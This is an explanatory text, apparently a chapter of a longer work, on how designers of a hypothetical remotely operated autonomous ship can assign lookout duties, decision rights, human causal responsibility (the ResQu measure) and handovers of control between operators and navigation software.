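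The operator's duty to keep a lookout on three ships is unclear, because it could mean watching live video or waiting for alerts. It also ignores context. A person's full attention may be justified in a harbour full of sailing dinghies, but much less so on an empty coast, and Porter and colleagues want the effort to be in proportion to the risk. The duty is also unachievable, since nobody can listen properly to microphones on three ships at once. Porter and colleagues' example of an impossible duty is expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. The lookout duty also conflicts with the operator's other duties. If one ship catches fire, the operator has to neglect either the fire or the lookout on the other two.

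A better version would be "The remote operator checks each object that the navigation system cannot identify. If the operator is dealing with an emergency, the centre supervisor gives the operator's other ships to a colleague." This version narrows the operator's duty and shows that the supervisor needs a colleague available to take over the other ships. The designers assign the continuous watching to the navigation system. Since software cannot hold a legal duty, they also need to link each of the system's tasks to a person or company with a duty to make sure that it works.

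The criteria come from legal and philosophical argument, and Porter and colleagues do not test whether people who use them assign duties better. But they take little effort to apply, and the second and fourth catch problems that a glance at a diagram would miss, such as a duty assigned to an owner who will be busy.

### Looking for faults

Sommerville lists six faults. The invented ship has already had an unassigned duty, the warning to nearby vessels when the connection fails. The other five all involve duties that do have an owner on paper:

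| Fault | What is wrong | How it could arise on the invented ship |
|---|---|---|
| Misassigned | The actor lacks the skill or the means | The operator has to judge engine vibration without any training in engines |
| Overloaded | The actor has too many duties to do them all properly | Two ships raise alerts while the operator is handling a third |
| Duplicated | Two actors each believe the duty is theirs | The operator and the master radio different intentions to the same ferry |
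| Uncommunicated | Nobody has told the actor | A relief supervisor does not know that supervisors telephone the coastguard |
| Fragile | Nobody can take over if the actor is unavailable | Only one technician knows how to align the cameras |

Overload is the easiest of these to miss, because designers tend to draw one ship at a time. Four duties look manageable in the diagram for one ship, but the operator has three ships, so twelve duties. Sommerville recommends combining the separate models and counting each person's duties.

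The hospital study behind Sommerville's method shows that a duty can have an obvious owner and still go undone. Ward nurses were supposed to update a database whenever a bed became free, but it was rarely accurate. Sometimes the nurses were too busy with patients, and sometimes they deliberately left a bed off so that a patient coming in for a planned operation would not lose it to someone else. The bed manager, a former nurse, knew about this and walked round the wards looking for beds.

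Comparing the responsibility model with the hospital's management structure helps explain why nobody simply ordered the nurses to update the database. The directorate manager had authority over bed allocation, but the nurses reported to a nursing director in another branch of the organisation. The invented ship could easily have the same problem. The master depends on clean cameras, but the technician who cleans them takes instructions from the maintenance contractor.

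The study is limited evidence for the method, because the researchers learned the nurses' reasons by spending time with the staff and drew the diagrams afterwards. Sommerville considers such observation the best way to discover how people actually divide their responsibilities, but admits that most organisations lack the time and money for it. The diagrams also did not lead to a fix. Even the administrators thought the nurses' way of working was often the best compromise, and Sommerville doubts that anyone could design a process that kept the database accurate.

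Ryan and colleagues made the search for faults more systematic and extended it to systems that use machine learning. They borrowed guidewords from the chemical industry, where engineers take each part of a plant and ask what would happen if there were too much of something, or none. Ryan and colleagues ask what would happen if a duty were missing, late, insufficient or incorrect, if two actors both did it, if the wrong actor did it, or if the right actor had too much else to do. They recommend doing this as a team, with software engineers, safety specialists, lawyers and people who know the work.

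Machine learning makes the chain of duties longer, because a mistake can start years before anyone uses the system. Ryan and colleagues tried their method on a tool they were developing for doctors who treat type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. The training data came from records that many unknown staff at different clinics had kept over a long period. When the researchers applied the guideword "insufficient" to those records, they saw that the tool might perform poorly for patients who were badly represented in the data. They therefore gave the developer the new task of checking the data's quality and compensating for gaps where possible. Using the same guideword, they found that someone also needed to assess the software tools used to build the predictor, since a bug there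 could affect its advice to doctors.

Many of the remedies for wrong or confusing predictions then fell to the doctor, who was to discuss the options with the patient, look at the tool's explanation and rely on clinical expertise. Each remedy was sensible, but together they could overload the doctor and lengthen consultations. Ryan and colleagues concluded that the tool might have increased the doctor's burden of risk. On an autonomous ship, it is equally tempting to have the remote operator check for problems, so designers should recount the operator's duties each time they add a check.

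The diabetes example is better evidence than the group's study of the Uber crash because the researchers did not know the outcome in advance. They found missing roles and tasks, and other experts reviewed the work. However, they were analysing their own tool, which they knew far better than an outside analyst would. They also say they have yet to show that the method finds real safety problems and helps to fix them. One possible test is to return to the diagram after an incident and check whether it had identified the cause, but it would be unethical to cause an incident just to run the test.

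### What a computer can check

A diagram with hundreds of links is too big to check reliably by eye. *Formalised responsibility modelling for automated socio-technical systems analysis* (Simpson, 2017) defines a stricter version of the notation that software can analyse. This version has only three kinds of entity (responsibilities, actors and resources) and fixed rules for connecting them. For example, an arrow for producing a resource can start at a responsibility but never at an actor. To show a technician producing a maintenance record, a modeller has to add the responsibility for producing it.

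One of Simpson's examples is a university exam. A student can sit the exam only if someone has prepared the hall and the lecturer has prepared the paper. The student therefore relies on the lecturer, even though no line joins them directly. The software can find such indirect reliance, along with unassigned responsibilities and overloaded actors, and can score how critical each part of the model is. The user can also disable parts of the model to see what happens. On the invented ship, a designer could remove the maintenance technician and trace the effect through dirty cameras to the lookout.

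There is also a constraint language for more complicated conditions, such as a duty that needs either of two actors. A question mark indicates something uncertain. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether the designers left a space blank on purpose or because nobody knows the answer.

Simpson tried the method in three ways. First, Simpson modelled the emergency plan for the Hunterston nuclear site and compared the model with an earlier study that used a less formal version of the notation. Second, Simpson modelled TCAS, the equipment that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions, and asked experts in the field to evaluate it. Third, seven people built their own models so that Simpson could study how they understood and used the notation. Simpson treats the two case studies as validating the method. They show that it can describe large organisations in which people and machines depend on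 each other, but not that it prevents accidents.

Simpson acknowledges that in all such studies it is hard to tell whether an insight came from the method or from knowing the subject, because a modeller usually learns a lot about the organisation while drawing the model. Simpson's partial solution is to build the model from one kind of source, such as manuals, and check it against another, such as interviews or incident reports. The designers of the invented ship could draw their diagram from the concept of operations and then ask remote operators to describe a night shift. If the operators' descriptions don't match the diagram, the diagram may be wrong, or people may have stopped following the procedure.

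The software cannot make that comparison. It will report a duty without an actor only if somebody put the duty in the model. If nobody thought to include cleaning the cameras, the model of the lookout will still pass every automatic check.

### The lookout on the invented ship

The designers already have a list of functions from Rule 5. They assign the navigation system to detect, classify and track objects continuously, and the remote operator to deal with any that remain unidentified. The software also monitors for horns and bells, and sends the operator a short recording of any sound it does not recognise. The two remaining duties, which are not in the rule, need more actors than the rest.

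While the ship is in port, the maintenance contractor sends a technician to wipe the camera lenses and sign a checklist. Two hours later, the ship is off the open coast, spray has dried on the forward camera, and nobody is aboard to wipe it. A second camera beside the first doesn't help, because the same spray has covered both. Radar still works, but the rule also requires a lookout by sight.

The shipbuilder can fit a washer to each camera, and the technician can fill the tank in port, but something still has to detect when a camera is dirty. A dirty camera may raise no alarm and just detect fewer boats, which an operator ashore may mistake for a quiet sea. The designers therefore give the navigation system a separate task of measuring image quality and starting the washer. If the picture does not improve, the operator starts the washer by hand. If that fails too, the operator informs the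 master, who decides whether the ship can continue.

Setting the classifier's acceptable error rate is a harder duty to assign. The classifier can fail to report a real boat, or report a boat when there is only a wave. The supplier can adjust it to make one error less common, but this makes the other more common. Suppose the ship meets ten small boats a day, an operator needs two minutes to dismiss a false alarm, and tests give the following results for two settings.

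| | Sensitive setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Small boats missed by the cameras | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Average time between misses | 20 days | 5 days |
| False alarms per ship | 4 an hour | 1 an hour |
| Operator's time on false alarms from three ships | 24 minutes an hour | 6 minutes an hour |

A missed boat will not necessarily be hit, because radar may detect it or its crew may keep clear. The sensitive setting is still clearly better for small boats, but it burdens the operator, who would spend two-fifths of the shift looking at waves.

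The designers assign the decision to the owner, who is better placed to make it than the supplier or the operator because the owner can change the number of operators. With one ship per operator, the sensitive setting would take up only eight minutes an hour. The supplier understands the classifier but does not know how busy the route is or how many ships each operator will have. The operator knows the workload but has not seen the tests. The owner writes the acceptable rate into the concept of operations for the flag state to approve, and the supplier must show that the software meets that rate at night and in rain as well as in clear daylight.

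Someone also has to check the rate once the ship is in service. A missed boat produces no alert, so the centre has to compare the camera records with radar and broadcast positions, and even this will not count a boat that appears in none of them. The supplier could do the comparison, but it would then be checking its own work, a kind of conflict that should be caught under Porter and colleagues' fourth criterion. The owner's designated person ashore, who already monitors safety, is a better choice.

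The finished diagram has eight duties:

| Duty | Who normally does it | Who steps in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, classify and track objects | Navigation system | Remote operator, using video and radar | Detection log |
| Check unidentified objects | Remote operator | A colleague whom the supervisor chooses | Alert log |
| Recognise horns and bells | Navigation system | Remote operator, using the recording | Sound recordings |
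| Clean the cameras and fill the washer tank in port | Maintenance technician | Another technician from the contractor | Signed checklist |
| Detect a dirty lens and wash it at sea | Navigation system | Remote operator | Image-quality log |
| Set the acceptable error rate | Owner | Owner's deputy | Approved concept of operations |
| Show that the classifier meets the rate | Software supplier | Independent tester whom the owner hires | Test report |
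| Count missed vessels in service | Designated person ashore | Designated person's deputy | Monthly comparison of records |

In Sommerville's notation, the actors in the second column would get filled squares and those in the third would get empty ones. In the accompanying accountability diagram, the master would be accountable for the goal of a proper lookout, and the owner for the goal of an acceptable error rate.

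Each row looks reasonable on its own, but together they could overload the remote operator, who appears in four of the eight rows, three times as the person who steps in, and has three ships. If a squall arrives when all three are on the same stretch of coast, their cameras will get dirty at the same time, and their classifiers will probably send the operator more unidentified objects. The supervisor could give one or two ships to a colleague, but only if somebody is free. The designers therefore add a ninth duty, keeping a spare operator on call when the forecast is bad, and assign it to the owner.

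## Recording who decides and how much the human contributes

The designers have divided up the hypothetical ship's lookout duties, but a lookout is useful only if somebody is authorized to act on what it reveals. When a ferry appears ahead, several actors could have a say in whether the ship changes course. The responsibility diagram therefore needs to show decision rights as well as duties.

### Four rights in one change of course

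For each kind of turn, the designers can ask who proposes it, who has to confirm it, who may veto it and who only hears about it. Confirming and vetoing are easy to confuse because both let a person stop a bad turn, but they have different results when the person does nothing. If the remote operator is busy with another ship, the ship will not make a turn that the operator has to confirm, but it will make one that the operator can only veto.

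Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* describes a Rolls-Royce controller for ship machinery that can act with or without a person's approval. In "Approval Required" mode, it changes the engine configuration only after a person agrees. In "Veto Option Available" mode, it makes the change after a set period unless a person objects. In "Information Only" mode, it makes the change and displays what it has done.

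The designers of the invented ship could use a different arrangement for each kind of turn:

| Change of course | Proposes | Confirms | May veto | Hears about it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small swerve within the preset limits | Navigation system | Nobody | Remote operator | Master, from the log | The ship turns |
| Sharper turn within the preset limits | Navigation system | Remote operator | Master | Centre supervisor | The ship slows down and alerts the supervisor |
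| New route | Remote operator | Master | Nobody | Centre supervisor | The ship keeps to the old route |

The MASS Code specifies only that the master approves a new route and that the navigation system can act freely within preset limits. The designers have to choose the rest, including the last column, which matters a great deal when one operator has three ships. The diagram shows the turn as a box, with an arrow from each actor labelled with that actor's decision right.

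A person with the right to approve or veto a decision also needs enough information to use that right. Serving and former Royal Navy staff who tried the Rolls-Royce controller found its decisions mostly logical in "Information Only" mode. When they had to approve or veto a decision, they found that the display gave them too little information and was difficult to interpret quickly. Mansor had used the same display for all three modes and added buttons for approving and vetoing. Too few people took part for the results to be statistically significant, but other designers could easily make the same mistake. Each "confirms" or "may veto" arrow should therefore have a resource beside it, such as the ferry's predicted track and the reason for the proposed turn.

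A task model, which breaks an operator's work into steps, can also include decision rights. Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues use such models to record who performs each function, who has authority and who is responsible. They observe that people usually understand these ideas well in the abstract but find them cumbersome to build into a development process.

### What the degrees of autonomy leave open

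It would be much quicker to describe the whole ship with one number. The International Maritime Organization used four degrees of autonomy in a review of its rules that it began in 2017, and the classification society Bureau Veritas has five degrees of automation. Myhre, Hellandsvik and Petersen (2023), in *On the Foundation of Autonomous Mobility*, set out both scales, which differ in how much they reveal about a change of course:

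| Degree | Description | Who decides on a turn |
|---|---|---|
| IMO One | Automated processes and decision support | Not stated, but presumably the crew |
| IMO Two | Remotely controlled, with seafarers on board | The centre or the crew |
| IMO Three | Remotely controlled, without seafarers on board | Somebody in the centre |
| IMO Four | Fully autonomous | The ship's own system |
| Bureau Veritas A0 | Human operated | A human |
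| Bureau Veritas A1 | Human directed | A human, after the system suggests an action |
| Bureau Veritas A2 | Human delegated | The system, but a human must confirm |
| Bureau Veritas A3 | Human supervised | The system, which informs a human |
| Bureau Veritas A4 | Full automation | The system, which informs a human in an emergency |

The Bureau Veritas scale comes much closer to recording decision rights. But "a human" in its five descriptions could mean the operator, the supervisor or the master, and none of the descriptions mentions a veto. Bureau Veritas also grades direct control from on board and remote control from ashore, each from none to full. Myhre and colleagues object that these grades show whether somebody is available to control the ship, but not who has control, and that they leave out control by software.

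Myhre and colleagues also object that the order of the IMO's degrees suggests remote control is a step towards full autonomy, when a ship could use both at different times for different work. They doubt that A2 is as safe as it looks, because monotonous work causes passive fatigue, and they would consider ruling this mode out. The invented ship has the same problem with its sharper turns, since an operator who has just approved 200 sensible turns may well approve a bad one. Myhre and colleagues prefer to start with who is responsible for control, an approach they had already proposed in *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* (2019).

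Rødseth and Wennersberg reject degrees of autonomy. In their view, a process either is autonomous under given conditions or it is not, and only one party is in control at any time. Whether the crew is on board or ashore affects how quickly they can respond, but not whether the ship is autonomous. A single number for a ship's autonomy also hides differences between its processes. For example, fire protection may have to be autonomous for the whole voyage, but navigation only for parts of it.

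Rødseth and Wennersberg also hold that an operator who can veto the automation's proposals is still in control. Frizell and Weir (2024) would probably disagree. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, they adapt the car industry's six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, to the roles on a warship. At level 3, the automation is in control but an operator has to monitor it, which fits the small swerves on the invented ship. The table of decision rights avoids this dispute by recording only that the system proposes the swerve, that the operator may veto it, and that the ship swerves if the operator does nothing.

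Levels can still be useful as a warning. Frizell and Weir advise designers to avoid level 3 because people are bad at monitoring a process that rarely needs them. In their example, the designers automate two roles in a team and ask one operator to monitor both. The level 3 relationship is obvious in a drawing of five people but could be hard to spot in a larger team, especially if the designers believe they have automated the whole task. The operator of the invented ship can veto the swerves of three ships, which makes three such relationships. On the open coast, where there is little traffic, the designers could remove the veto and keep the operator informed.

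Scales also have administrative uses. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that the IMO used its degrees to relate automation to existing rules, and that the classification societies DNV and Lloyd's Register use theirs to set requirements for equipment. The railways' scale is probably the most useful, because each grade adds particular functions. At grade 2 the system controls acceleration and braking, and at grade 3 it must also prevent collisions with people and obstacles, so anyone who orders a grade 3 train knows what it has to do. The IMO's degrees don't list functions in this way, so a shipowner who orders a "degree three" ship still has to specify who decides what.

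### Ability, authority, control and responsibility in one drawing

The right to make a decision is of little use to someone who is unable to exercise it. The A2CR diagram, which came from research on highly automated cars, therefore shows rights and abilities together. Its name stands for ability, authority, control and responsibility. Ability includes the skill, time and equipment needed to do something, and control is an actor's actual influence on events. Responsibility here covers both the duty beforehand and the blame afterwards.

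The diagram shows how one human and one machine share a task:

- A horizontal scale runs from full human control at one end to full machine control at the other.
- A bar above the scale marks every division of control that the human can handle, and a bar below it does the same for the machine. If the machine always needs some help, its bar stops short of full machine control.
- Small boxes mark the divisions that the designers allow. The one in use has a solid border and the others have dashed borders.
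- Arrows show who may change the division. A solid arrow means that the actor can make the change, and a dashed arrow means that the actor can only propose it.
- The letter C marks where control is supposed to be, vertical lines mark where it actually is, and the letter R marks how responsibility is divided.

Designers can then check the drawing against a simple rule:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

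Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they can handle. Whoever has control should have the ability and authority to exercise it, and an actor with more control should carry more of the responsibility. The machine's share of the responsibility belongs to the people and organisations behind it.

The rule is easy to break by accident. Suppose the supplier of the navigation system blocks manual steering for 90 seconds whenever the system begins an avoiding turn, in case the operator steers the wrong way at the last moment. But the concept of operations still makes the operator responsible for keeping the ship inside the fairway. At 12 knots the ship travels about 560 metres in 90 seconds, which could easily take it out of a narrow channel and aground. In the diagram, the R is at the human end of the scale while the only permitted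 box is at the machine end.

The designers could remove the block or reassign the duty. If they keep the block, the supplier and the owner should be responsible for where the ship goes during those 90 seconds. The designers would also have to let the master override the block, since under the MASS Code the master should have the means to intervene.

Removing the block would not necessarily make the ship safer. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether a human must have final authority over automation depends on the context. The car researchers deliberately broke their own rule in the opposite direction, giving the driver more authority than ability. Their automation takes over in an emergency that develops too fast for the driver, but the driver can still override it because the law required this. A breach of the rule is therefore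 a reason to ask the designers to justify it. Responsibility without authority is much harder to justify, because the operator may be punished for something the design made impossible to prevent.

The A2CR diagram can show only one human and one machine, so the invented example needs a separate diagram for each ship the operator watches. Designers have to remember to shorten the operator's ability bar on one diagram when another ship needs attention. They also have to judge the length of every bar themselves, so an optimistic designer can make almost any arrangement look consistent.

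### Calculating the human share

An operator may have the authority and ability to overrule every decision and still make almost no difference to what the ship does. Douer and Meyer (2018) developed a way to calculate how much difference the human makes in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. ResQu measures only causal responsibility, so a human share of 0.3 does not mean the human bears 30% of the blame.

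The measure comes from information theory and is based on entropy, which is the average uncertainty about something that can turn out in several ways. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

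Suppose an investigator wants to predict whether the operator will take control of the ship. Without any other information, the uncertainty is H(X). The investigator then learns whether the system raised an alert, and the uncertainty falls to H(X|Y). Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else in the system adds random noise, so whatever uncertainty remains must come from the human. They define the human's share as the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

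human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

This version applies to a system that only raises alerts and leaves the action to the human. In the general version, the numerator is the uncertainty about the final action given everything the automation measured, concluded and chose. In both versions, the human's share ranges from 0, if the automation's output completely determines the action, to 1, if the action has no connection with the automation.

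To work through an example, suppose that alerts and non-alerts are equally likely and that the operator follows the automation 95% of the time. The operator takes control after 95% of alerts and after 5% of non-alerts, which comes to half of all cases. H(X) is therefore 1 bit. Once the investigator knows whether there was an alert, only the 5% chance of a surprise remains:

H(X|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

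The human share is 0.29 / 1 = 0.29. It is much larger than 5% because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare surprises. The same calculation for other operators gives:

| How often the operator follows the automation | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

These figures apply only when alerts are as common as non-alerts. Suppose the system raises an alert in one period out of 20. If the operator still follows the system 95% of the time, with or without an alert, half of all interventions happen without an alert and the human's share rises to 0.63. If the operator takes control in only one out of 1,000 periods without an alert, the human's share falls to 0.09. The designers therefore need to count interventions with and without alerts separately.

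Douer and Meyer also calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. They rated the human and the machine by how well each distinguishes a real target from a false one. The human share falls as the machine improves and rises as the human improves. When the machine's score is more than twice the human's, the share drops below 20%, even if the human always makes the final decision. An A2CR diagram could then show that a person has full authority even though they hardly affect the result.

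### What people did and felt in experiments

Real operators are not perfectly rational, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 90 students in two experiments. The students played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items based on the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the output of an automated classifier. The researchers made the task harder for some students than for others and varied the classifier's accuracy.

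| Student's ability | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46%, and 43% in the second experiment |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low | Accurate, but with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

Most of the predictions were fairly close. The big exception was students with low ability and an accurate classifier, who contributed far more than they should have. They overestimated their own judgement and would have got better results by ignoring the rectangle and following the coloured square. A larger human share is therefore not always an improvement, and designers who set a minimum share for the remote operator could encourage the operator to reject good advice.

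The last row is relevant to the classifier on the invented ship, which the owner can set to miss fewer boats but raise more false alarms. In the experiment, a classifier that missed almost no defects but raised many false alarms led students to rely on it less, and their share roughly doubled. Remote operators might react the same way to a sensitive setting. Their share would then rise because the alerts had become less useful to them, even though they had no more authority than before.

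The students also rated how much they had contributed. On average, their ratings closely followed their measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six groups. But the ratings depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. If the designers asked remote operators how much influence they had, the answers might mainly reflect the operators' opinion of the software. Watching what operators do would be more reliable. The students made quick decisions about rectangles, so the percentages probably do not carry over to work in a remote operations centre.

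Feeling responsible also depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen listed six possible actions each time, but for some participants an AI system had greyed out all but four, two or one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but people with two felt no less responsible than people with six.

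Designers might respond to this result by adding a bad second option just to make operators feel responsible. Faas and colleagues call such options "pseudo-choices" and consider oversight that relies on them ineffective. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. The "confirms" arrow on the invented ship has the same weakness if the screen offers the operator only one turn and a button to refuse it, because refusing is hardly a real option with a ferry ahead. The system should offer at least one other workable manoeuvre, such as slowing down. But Faas and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions only when they had a single option, so giving operators a real choice may make their decisions somewhat less accurate.

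### Limits of the measure

ResQu ignores time and assumes that the human always manages to decide. Douer and Meyer therefore calculate the same share of responsibility for an operator who has to authorise an action as for one who can only abort it, because the flow of information is the same in both arrangements. On the invented ship, an operator dealing with a fire on another vessel may miss the chance to veto a swerve. The ship will then turn, which it would not do if the operator had to authorise the swerve. The calculation cannot replace the last column of the decision table, so the designers have to check separately whether the operator has time to respond.

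The measure also assumes that the human and the machine behave in much the same way over time. But tired operators may agree with everything the machine suggests, and new ones may change their habits as they learn. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the human's share at different times, or calculating it only for periods when performance is stable. A software update would also be a good reason to recalculate it.

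More seriously, the measure does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Suppose again that alerts and non-alerts are equally likely. An operator who overrules the automation only in the one case in 100 where it is wrong has a share of 0.08. An operator who overrules it at random in one case in 100 has the same share. An operator who ignores the automation and tosses a coin has a share of 1.

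The average also cannot be applied to a single accident, because one event gives no probabilities to calculate it from. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human's own observations, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was, given everything the human knew at the time.

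In an example from Douer and Meyer, a warning system reports a danger. The warning alone would make the danger 72% likely, while the operator's own observation alone would make it 1% likely. A rational operator combines the two, arrives at 8%, and ignores the warning, but the danger turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer calculate that 79% of the information came from the operator, who therefore had a large influence on the bad outcome, but they still give the decision the highest possible score for reasonableness.

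Somebody has to choose the values that the reasonableness score assigns to each outcome, such as missing a real danger. The score also depends on the units of these values. In the example, acting on the warning scores almost zero, but it would score 0.20 if every value were ten times smaller, even though the choice is the same. An owner and an injured fisherman could therefore get different scores from the same facts.

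The designers of the invented ship could test the "confirms" arrow by putting the operator in a simulator where the navigation system proposes some wrong turns among the sensible ones. If the operator approves nearly all the proposals, including the wrong ones, the arrow should not count as a safeguard. The designers would then have to give the operator better information or fewer ships, or assign the checking to someone else. If the operator stops the wrong turns and allows the others, the arrow is worth keeping, even if the operator's calculated share is small.

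## Recording how responsibility passes between people and automation

The decision table for the invented ship applies while the navigation system is steering. In harbour the remote operator steers, so control has to pass to the navigation system on the way out and back to the operator before the next port. This handover of control, and of responsibility for it, can go wrong even when both steer well. The operator may stop steering before the system has taken over, or each may correct the other's turns. Three papers from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF start with a new definition of autonomy and end with a set of rules for deciding who has control.

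### Starting from who will answer

SINTEF's definition of autonomy, which is based on responsibility instead of function, comes from the 2019 paper *A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation*. If two ships run the same software, but a captain on the bridge is responsible for one and the software's creator is responsible for the other, only the second is autonomous under this definition.

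*Integrating accountability in the systems design of autonomous and remote-controlled operations* (Myhre, Rødseth and Petersen, 2020) proposes a design method based on accountability and applies it to a hypothetical vessel that could sail both autonomously and under remote control. On such a vessel, the person or company accountable may change during a voyage, even though the hull, engines and cameras stay the same.

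The designers of the hypothetical ship could decide who will be accountable for it on each stretch of water before they choose the equipment. Otherwise, they may find that nobody is willing to be accountable for what the equipment does. If the software supplier is accountable in the fairway, it will want a say in where the cameras go and how often someone services them. If the remote operator is, they will want a better video connection and fewer ships to oversee.

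### Five principles for a digital driver

In 2023, Myhre and colleagues introduced the "digital driver", software that takes the place of a human driver and operates a vehicle through a defined interface. The vehicle may be a car, a train, a ship or an aircraft. They proposed five principles:

1. A digital driver may assume responsibility for controlling a vehicle.
2. The manufacturer of the digital driver is legally liable for any action it causes.
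3. A human or another digital driver may offer it responsibility.
4. It may accept or refuse the offer.
5. Whoever passed the responsibility on may take it back at any time.

When a digital driver is responsible, it is fully responsible and cannot rely on a human to step in. This excludes level 3 on the car industry's scale, where the human driver must be ready to take over. The software does not have to handle every situation, but it must recognise and avoid those it cannot handle, as a careful human driver would.

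It also has to be clear what belongs to the digital driver. Myhre and colleagues accept software that runs either on the vehicle or on distant servers, as long as this boundary is clear. On the invented ship, the cameras are hard to assign. If they belong to the digital driver, the supplier is liable when a dirty lens hides a boat, even though another company's technician cleans the lenses. If they do not, the supplier may argue that its software steered correctly based on the picture it received. That argument is fairly weak, because the software should recognise when a picture is blurred.

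A digital driver's right to refuse responsibility follows from its manufacturer's liability. Myhre and colleagues think that a digital driver should have responsibility only if its manufacturer is "comfortable" with that. The software refuses an offer of responsibility when conditions fall outside limits that the manufacturer set in advance, so the manufacturer made the real decision, perhaps years earlier.

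A digital driver can get responsibility only when it is offered, so every chain of handovers begins with a human. The navigation system could offer control to docking software from a different supplier, but only if somebody ashore had first offered control to the navigation system. After accepting, a digital driver keeps the responsibility until the operation is complete, unless somebody takes it back. Both sides therefore need to know exactly what the operation includes.

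The right to take back control creates a ranking. Only someone who has held responsibility for an operation and passed it on may reclaim it. To pass it on again, that person must make a new offer, which the software may refuse.

Myhre and colleagues illustrate the principles with a car trip through four points, A to D. The human can drive the whole way, but the software is certified only for the stretch from B to C. At B, the software informs the human that it can take over. The human offers responsibility and the software accepts. Near C, the software alerts the human that its stretch is about to end. If the human takes control back, the trip continues to D. If the human does nothing, the car stops safely before C and waits, because the software must never force responsibility on a human who may be asleep or looking at a phone.

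The trip is the paper's only case, and nothing goes wrong in it. Myhre and colleagues do not regard the principles as final, and expect real cases to be "the ultimate test". A ship with its operator ashore is a harder case than theirs, because the operator can reach it only through a data connection.

### The voyage of the invented ship

The principles give the following handovers between one harbour and the next:

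| Stage | Who offers | Who accepts | Who controls | Who answers for the steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving harbour | Master ashore | Remote operator | Remote operator | Remote operator and master |
| Fairway | Remote operator, before the harbour mouth | Navigation system | Navigation system | Software supplier |
| Open coast | Remote operator, before the last buoy | Navigation system | Navigation system | Software supplier |
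| Entering the next harbour | Nobody, because the operator takes control back | Nobody | Remote operator | Remote operator and master |

While the operator steers in harbour, the supervisor gives the other two ships to a colleague. The principles assign liability only for digital drivers, so the ordinary rules determine who answers for a human's steering. Under the MASS Code, the master would have to appear in every row of the last column.

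The fairway and the open coast are separate operations here, although the same software steers the ship through both. If one offer covered the whole voyage, the navigation system would have to determine at the harbour mouth whether it could handle the weather on the coast several hours later. The operator can make the second offer, for the open coast, while the ship is still in the fairway, because the principles allow a human to make an offer without being the one in control.

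Designers should specify what the log records for each handover. For example, it might record that the operator offered control at 10:42 for the stretch from the harbour mouth to the last buoy, in visibility of three nautical miles, and that the navigation system accepted four seconds later. Responsibility passes when the system accepts, so the operator remains responsible for those four seconds and must keep steering. In an A2CR diagram of this arrangement, the operator's arrow towards machine control is dashed because the operator can only propose that change, and the arrow back towards human control is solid.

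The designers also have to decide whether to define the stages by buoys or by conditions. The car in the example has a certificate for a particular stretch of road. Guidelines for approving autonomous ship systems similarly focus on particular operations in a particular area, according to *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021). Moving a ship to another coast, or selling it, may then require a costly new approval. An operational envelope instead describes the conditions under which a system is designed to operate and the matching forms of human control. If the invented ship had one, the navigation system could check an offer against visibility, traffic and the state of the connection, and the same check would work in another country's fairway.

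### A refused offer

Suppose that fog covers the open coast. As the ship approaches the last buoy, the operator offers the navigation system responsibility for that stage, and the system rejects the request because visibility is below its limit. The system is still responsible for the fairway, but only as far as the buoy. The operator can take control and steer on through the fog, or let the ship stop.

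Unlike a car, which can usually pull over, a ship that stops in a fairway blocks the channel, so before the ship stops, the navigation system has to bring it to water where it can anchor or hold its position. The designers should choose a waiting area near the end of each stage, and the system should refuse any stage whose waiting area is full or too exposed for the weather. Otherwise it could accept a fairway stage and then have nowhere safe to stop the ship.

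A refusal also creates work for the operator ashore. The same fog may cause the software on the operator's other two ships to refuse, and one person cannot steer three ships. The owner needs enough operators for a day when every system refuses, or must accept that some ships will wait and deliver late.

Myhre and colleagues also want a digital driver to be able to refuse a handover when the human offering it does not have the situation under control. Without this rule, an operator who was about to hit a ferry could hand over the ship and leave the supplier to answer for the collision. But the human has no such protection when taking control back, and may become fully responsible for a ship that is already in trouble.

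### An operator who does not respond

As the ship approaches the next harbour, the navigation system notifies the operator that its stage is about to end. How early it should do so depends on how long a person needs to take over safely. If the operator does not respond, the ship goes to the waiting area, just as the car stopped before C. Responsibility stays with the system, so a person never has it without knowing.

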